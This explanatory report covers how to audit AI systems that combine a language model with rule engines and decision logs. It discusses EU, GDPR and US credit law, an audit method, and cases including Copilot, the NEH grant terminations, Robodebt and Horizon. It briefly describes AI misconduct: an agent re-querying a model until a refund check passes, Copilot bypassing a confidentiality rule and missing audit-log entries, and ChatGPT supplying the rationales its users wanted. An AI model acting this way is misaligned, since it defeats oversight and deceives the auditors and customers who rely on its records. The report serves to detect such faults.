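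The same regulation postponed all three articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the shop's credit system goes on sale in November 2027, the shop could run it for years without an Article 12 log. Much will depend on whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

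No authority can therefore have enforced Article 12 yet, and there are no enforcement cases to show how much weight a rule-firing log would carry.

If a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The July regulation doesn't amend this article, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is arguable whether anyone can use the right before then. A rule-firing log would help the shop answer such a request, provided that the answer also tells the customer that the shop used a model to judge her employment.

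### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international one being drafted for logging in AI systems. The draft went to an international vote between November 2025 and February 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European standards bodies' edition of it. The text had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German edition as an unfinished project.

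A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is further behind. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027. Smith explains that the European standards in this programme are the ones designed to create a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows them can assume it meets the Act until somebody shows otherwise. As of October 2026, the shop can't yet rely on that protection for its logs.

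The 2025 draft gives events triggered by policy rules as an example of what to log, so rule firings fit easily. But following the draft doesn't by itself make a log trustworthy. The company chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also set its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity. The draft lists checks that the data are accurate, complete and free from tampering only among the things that logging "can include".

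According to VDE's summary, the draft requires logs to capture failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, which would improve on the shop's current log. Those fields would expose an agent that kept querying the model about the same grinder until it returned "defective".

### Reasons for a customer who was turned down

EU data-protection law already gives people rights over automated decisions, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. When a decision with serious effects is fully automated, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically.

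The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

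A rule layer makes it easy to show which fact would have changed a decision. Suppose a shop refuses credit to a customer who earns €1,900 because the model marked her employment as unstable. The shop can change that one fact, replay the decision and tell her that it would otherwise have approved her. But this doesn't explain how the model used her payslips, which are the personal data in question, and the log doesn't contain that information. To find out, the shop would have to change details in the payslips and run the model again.

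US credit law requires something closer to what a rule-firing log provides. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or a low score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If one negative factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor, and a rule layer can identify it exactly.

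Under the commentary, a lender also needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Regulation B's sample form includes "temporary or irregular employment" among its reasons, so the shop could take the failed condition from its log and print a familiar, specific reason. That reason would be inaccurate if the model's output had actually depended on the applicant's surname or address, and the log would not show this.

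Many programs stop checking a rule that requires several conditions as soon as one fails, which can also make the notice incomplete. If a customer fails on both income and employment, such a program may record only income. Regulation B doesn't allow lenders to leave out a principal reason, so the rule layer should evaluate and record every condition, even after one fails. Lenders must also keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

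### An audit in six steps

None of these laws specifies how an auditor should test a hybrid system. Nian and colleagues describe auditing as reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the 1,000 refund requests, the shop paid 140 refunds, 45 of which broke the norm. An auditor could examine these requests as follows.

1. Fix the rule version. The auditor obtains revision 12 of the refund rules, every other revision in force during the period and the dates of the changes, and compares each revision with the written norm. This can expose a mistranslation, such as "less than" for "or less", or a rule that somebody loosened for a weekend. It also shows whether any rule ran in advisory mode.

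2. Verify integrity. The auditor recalculates the hash chain and compares its final fingerprint with a copy that someone outside the shop has held. A mismatch reveals that somebody has edited or deleted entries since the copy left the shop.

3. Reconcile the log with independent records. If the payment service's statement shows €780 more than the log's 140 refunds of €260, three refunds never reached the log. The same comparison can find logged refunds that nobody paid.

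4. Replay the rules. The auditor runs the recorded facts through the rules for all 1,000 requests. This finds verdicts that don't follow from the facts, whether because of a software bug, the wrong revision or a false entry. An auditor who uses the shop's own engine will reproduce any bug in it, but these three rules fit in a spreadsheet formula. Replay finds none of the 45 wrong refunds.

5. Re-judge a sample of facts from the evidence. Someone examines returned grinders, photographs or repair reports and decides whether each item was defective, without relying on the model's answer. This is the step that can find the 45 wrong refunds.

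6. Change rules or facts and rerun the cases in a test copy of the system. The rule-removal test belongs here, as do paired complaints that differ only in the customer's name or in a threat to post a bad review. These tests can find unequal treatment among refunds that each complied with the norm.

The order matters because each step relies on the ones before it. If the auditor draws the sample before reconciling the log with the payments, the sample cannot include the three missing refunds. If the rule text is wrong, replay confirms the wrong verdict.

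In this example, the quickest steps find the least. Checking 10,000 decisions would take under a minute and a half at the 8.3 milliseconds per call that Nian and colleagues measured for their gate. Inspecting 30 grinders at 15 minutes each would take a full working day, and is possible only if the shop still has them. A shop that scraps returned items within a week has to set some aside at random, or the auditor will be able to inspect only the customers' messages.

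Guo and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which superficial checks or proof that a company has policies replace a technical audit of the system's reasoning. The warning applies equally to a technical audit that stops after replay.

### How many cases to re-judge

Suppose an auditor re-judges n randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a small sample can miss rare errors. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

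    (1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For samples of this size, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. A sample of 300 with no errors is good evidence that fewer than about one case in a hundred is wrong. If the shop paid 10,000 refunds, nearly 100 of them could still be wrong.

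Which cases an auditor samples can matter more than how many. The 1,000 requests were part of a batch of 10,000, and the rest were for €200 or less. The 45 wrong refunds are 0.45% of that batch. A random sample of 300 from the whole batch has about a one in four chance of containing none of them. The auditor could then correctly report an error rate below 1%, even though almost a third of the large refunds broke the norm.

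The log solves this problem by letting the auditor pick out the 140 refunds that depended on "defective: yes" and sample only those. This makes it much more useful here than a prompt-only agent's case notes. A random sample of 30 of these refunds should contain about ten wrong ones, since 30 × 45/140 ≈ 9.6. The chance that all 30 are correct is less than one in 500,000.

Thirty inspections are enough to show that the shop has a serious problem, but not to calculate its losses. If the auditor finds ten wrong refunds among the 30, the total among the 140 could be anywhere from about 25 to 70. Narrowing the estimate to within five percentage points would take about 100 inspections, so the auditor might as well inspect all 140.

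Wrong refusals are much harder to find this way. Five of the 860 items the model classified as sound were defective. An auditor who sampled 30 refusals would miss all five about 84% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to examine 387 items, most of which customers would still have at home. Customers' appeals are a more practical way to find wrong refusals, although people who don't know why the shop refused them are less likely to appeal.

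### Reviewers who see the rule trace

This arithmetic assumes that the person who re-judges a case does so correctly. A rule trace might help her find the fact that matters, but it might also make the decision look sound before she has examined it. Research on human reviewers gives some support to both possibilities, though the main experiments tested explanations other than rule traces.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes,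 for instance on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The paper attributes this to information overload.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined performance of person and AI.

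Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) got a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check.

That difference probably matters for rule traces. A reviewer can check "R1 failed because €260 is more than €200" in a second, so she should catch an error there. She can't check "R2 fired because the item is defective" from the trace alone, though that entry also has a rule number and timestamp. The trace would be more useful if it linked to the customer's message or a photograph. The earlier finding that Claude Fable accepted more bad orders after reading the trader's explanation suggests that replacing the human reviewer with a model wouldn't remove the problem.

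A cautious auditor would therefore have the reviewer record her own judgment from the evidence before she sees the trace. The auditor can also estimate how many errors the reviewer misses by adding files with known errors. Suppose the reviewer gets all 140 files plus 20 that the auditor knows to be wrong, and she catches 12 of the 20, or 60%. If she also reports 27 errors among the real files, the true number is probably nearer 45 (27/0.6). With only 20 planted files, this estimate is rough, with a range of about 33 to 75.

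The log can provide another warning sign if it also records what reviewers do. A manager at the shop who approves every refund within three seconds, for example, probably isn't reading the complaints. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital group whose language model drafts notes for doctors to check, and say investigators would need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits.

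### Access, cost and independence

The ISO draft distinguishes internal audits, audits by interested parties such as customers, and audits by independent organisations or government agencies. Much of the checking that the AI Act requires before sale is internal. According to the European Union's July regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses on its list of systems that outside assessors examine. The provider of the shop's credit system would therefore assess its own product.

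Even for biometric systems, an assessor may not be competent to audit both parts of a hybrid design. The regulation gives assessors separate codes for symbolic AI and expert systems, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies, including agents. An assessor who specializes in expert systems could examine the rule layer thoroughly but be poorly qualified to judge the language model that supplies its facts.

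Once a system has been sold, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents kept under the AI Act. They apply to the market surveillance authority, which must request the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on in accessible language and a machine-readable format. They couldn't obtain the refund log this way, because the shop doesn't keep that log under the Act. The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies it supervises, impose daily penalties on them, and fine them for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

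Private auditors need permission to see the logs. According to VDE's summary of the ISO draft, a company may give outsiders access only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion. These conditions protect customers, but a reluctant company can also cite them to delay access. An auditor with only the log can complete steps 2 and 4, but the other steps require the written norm, the payment records, the evidence and a working test copy.

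The company also decides what its log contains. According to the ISO draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so some gaps will be unintentional. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether a gap is deliberate. Before looking at the log, she should list the facts needed to check each norm. If the shop logs approvals for small refunds but not for large ones, she will then see the gap when she compares the log with her list.

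She should also choose the sample herself, but only after the shop has given her the final fingerprint of its log. If the shop knows beforehand which 30 refunds she will inspect, it can alter those files before she sees them. Once she has the fingerprint, the shop can't change the log entries without her noticing, although it could still tamper with evidence stored elsewhere.

The auditor's financial incentive is harder to deal with. If the shop pays her and can replace her next year, she has a reason to stop after replay, which costs little and produces a clean result. A regulator or an insurer could appoint her instead, but somebody still has to pay for the inspections. At a minimum, her report should state which of the six steps she carried out, how many facts she re-judged and who selected them. Nian and colleagues propose a short, standard "Auditability Card" for describing agent systems,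 and the shop could publish these details with it.

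## Deployed systems whose rules or logs gave only apparent transparency

An auditor who only replays a log can approve one that is misleading. Organisations have similarly trusted a rule that anyone could inspect, or a record that looked complete, until a court, an inquiry or an outside expert showed that the rule or record misrepresented what had happened.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of the whole chain in the grinder example, where a language model supplies a false fact, a rule engine applies a rule to it, and somebody relies on the log. The closest cases with language models contain only part of that chain. The two most thoroughly investigated cases, Robodebt and Horizon, did not involve a language model.

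This absence is weak evidence that such failures are rare. The log entry for a wrong refund looks like the entry for a correct one, so a company may never notice the error, and if it does, it has little reason to publish it. If each serious failure had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 36% chance that none of twenty failures did. But the absence doesn't show that failures are common either, since few companies may yet use such systems for decisions that anyone would take to court.

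### A confidentiality rule that missed two folders

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language-model assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Companies can set a rule that stops it from processing anything labelled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked. The author sent a labelled message about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

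On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot was summarising emails despite their labels. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and the fix was still reaching customers on 10 February. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a notice in which Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot was processing the messages incorrectly.

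An administrator who checked the settings during those weeks would have seen that the right rule was switched on, but not that Copilot was ignoring it in two folders. The damage may have been small, because the messages were in users' own folders. No company is publicly known to have cited the rule to a court or regulator as proof of compliance, so this is only a partial example of misleading evidence.

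Sending a labelled message and asking Copilot about it would have exposed the fault, because sent messages normally end up in Sent Items. Office365ITPros calls this an easy test. It belongs in the last step of the six-step audit, which runs cases in a test copy. Because the explicit rule excluded every labelled item, customers could prove the fault with one summary of a labelled email. An instruction to "be careful with sensitive material" would have left it open to dispute whether that summary broke the rule.

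### An access log with missing files

Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record when Copilot reads a file for somebody. In July 2025, a developer at the security company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had read the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he discovered this by accident while trying to generate log entries to test a product. A researcher at another company had reported the problem a year earlier.

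Accounts differ on how much was missing. Pistachio describes an empty log, while Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, describes records that lacked data about the files. The difference matters because a record without a file name still shows an investigator that an employee used Copilot at a certain time, while a missing record gives the investigator no reason to look further.

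Pistachio points out that companies use these logs to find out what a departing employee took and to meet health-privacy rules. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 but told Pistachio that it didn't plan to notify customers, so a company that searches its older logs could still wrongly clear someone.

Pistachio sells security products and benefits from attention to the fault, but Microsoft itself classified it as "important". OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions no specific harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because the most likely harm is an investigation that fails to detect access to sensitive files.

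A company could have found the gap by asking Copilot to summarise ten known files and counting the log entries, a small-scale way of reconciling the log with an independent record. Recalculating a hash chain would not have revealed the gap, because the system never wrote the entries properly in the first place.

### Conflicting reasons for ending 1,400 grants

In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled the terminations unlawful. The process used a language model to answer a fixed factual question and recorded a reason for each answer, but it had no rule engine.

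Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office, were looking for National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated the grants. For each grant the staff had not linked to DEI, a DOGE official gave ChatGPT a short description and asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI". ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. The official didn't define DEI or provide the grant applications.

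One project examined how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. ChatGPT answered "yes", and its explanation only described that influence and ended with "#DEI". The official put the answers into spreadsheets as "DEI Rationales". The spreadsheets went to the agency's acting chair, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers later showed him examples, he disagreed with several.

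Someone trying to find out why a grant had ended would have got a different answer from each source:

| Source | Reason for the termination |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | the project relates to DEI |
| One version of the letter to grantees | the grant no longer fits the agency's priorities and fails to comply with its terms |
| The government's original 27 documents for the court | no explanation of how anyone selected the grants |
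| Later documents and testimony | DOGE officials selected grants using the administration that awarded them, keywords, DEI ratings and ChatGPT's answers |

The letters carried the acting chair's name, but DOGE staff sent them and typed his signature. McMahon found that the terminations were not based on findings that particular recipients had broken their terms. The use of ChatGPT emerged only after she ordered the government to complete its record and allowed discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

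The reasons recorded in the spreadsheet may not be the real reasons for the cancellations either. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the previous administration survived. With roughly 97% of grants cancelled, a DEI label could hardly have made much difference to most of them. The acting chair asked DOGE officials to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but they refused.

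McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons because it inferred that the officials wanted them. This is plausible, but the opinion describes no test of it. An auditor could test it by running the same descriptions with a neutral question, or with one that asks for reasons to keep each grant, and counting how many answers change. Reading a sample of the applications would have exposed the weak classifications sooner.

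The spreadsheet was still valuable evidence because it paired each description with ChatGPT's answer, so the court could see that some answers fit their descriptions poorly. According to SDNY Blog's legal summary of the case, *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*, the government tried to play down ChatGPT's role as an "intermediary step". The court replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. Better answers from ChatGPT would probably not have changed the outcome, because McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

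### A faulty report on coded welfare rules

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, whose software runs on coded rules, applies to people who must meet obligations such as looking for work to keep their benefits. The subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the fault as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The Ombudsman found that agencies had cancelled payments unlawfully, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. A log of correctly applied rules could not have revealed this, because an auditor would have had to compare the code with the current law.

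The responsible government department had hired Deloitte to review the system, including whether people could trace the coded rules back to the law. Deloitte used generative AI in the review, and its published report contained false or faulty references. Region, a local news site, reported that a corrected version in October 2025 removed more than a dozen errors. In its apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

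An academic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done the core analysis and Deloitte had not originally disclosed this. The department replied that the substance of the review stood, and declined to say whether it thought AI had caused the errors. A faulty reference prevents readers from using it to check a finding about the software, even if the finding is correct, and this matters in a report meant to give independent assurance. Looking up each reference before publication would have exposed the problem.

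### Robodebt: a simple rule and false incomes

Robodebt, which had no language model, was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits. According to Services Australia, which now administers those benefits, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued in various forms until late 2019. The scheme compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, it could divide the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, even though entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

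To illustrate the problem, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A student claims it for 13 fortnights while earning nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
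|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Replaying the calculation would give a debt of $5,850 every time. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If someone claims the full benefit all year but earns $200 in half of the fortnights, the true debt is $650. Their average income is $100 a fortnight, so the calculated debt is zero.

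The government demanded money based on these calculations and used debt collectors to pursue it. After the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, the government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt based on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the law on calculating income. In the inquiry report's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

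Comparing the rule with the Social Security Act would have exposed the legal fault, and checking payslips would have exposed the false incomes. Even if only one debt in ten had been wrong, a random sample of 30 debts would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

The scheme was easy to criticise because its rule was simple, and anyone with a year of payslips could show why it failed. But according to the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, most of the people affected became targets after early 2017, by which time the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent. Lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner had all been in a position to examine it. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) discusses each as a check that did not or could not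 stop the scheme.

### Horizon: accounts that courts trusted

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu that also had no language model. If a branch held less cash than Horizon's records showed, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster who ran the branch cover the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting, in many cases relying on Horizon's figures.

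For most of that time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. It was hard for subpostmasters to produce such evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records.

In December 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls and that its early version was "not remotely robust". The court also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. A remote entry could look as if it came from the branch.

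One bug duplicated cash transfers. At Dalmellington in Scotland, a subpostmaster transferred £8,000 to another branch and the system recorded it four times, creating a false £24,000 shortfall. Each entry looked like an ordinary transfer, and a signature or hash chain would have protected all four from alteration, including the three false ones. Comparing the entries with the physical cash pouch would have shown that only one transfer took place. To detect remote changes, an auditor would have needed a trustworthy record of Fujitsu staff's actions, kept outside their control.

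Fujitsu's own fault reports did much to expose the problem. The claimants' expert identified bugs using the "Known Error Log" and the records of individual faults that Fujitsu's engineers had kept. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the error log. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose evidence. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version could produce errors.

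### What helped investigators

Explicit rules made some of these faults much easier to prove. One labelled email was enough to show that Copilot's rule had failed, and one set of payslips could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong. The NEH spreadsheet similarly made faults in ChatGPT's classifications easier to prove. Horizon's faults were harder to prove from its accounts, because the false entries looked like real ones and investigators needed the fault reports to tell them apart.

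Faults that were easy to prove were not always fixed quickly. Microsoft, which had paying customers and little reason to defend the folder error, began repairing it within weeks of the first reports. The Australian government was recovering money through Robodebt and defending its own policy, and the scheme continued for more than two years after its problems became apparent.

These cases probably make records look more useful than they are, because failures that leave good evidence are more likely to reach a court or the press. Even so, they suggest a cheap improvement for the online shop, which could keep complaints, reports of known faults and records of manual changes for as long as the rule-firing log, and give auditors them all together. If several customers had complained that the model misjudged their grinders, the auditor would know which entries to check first.
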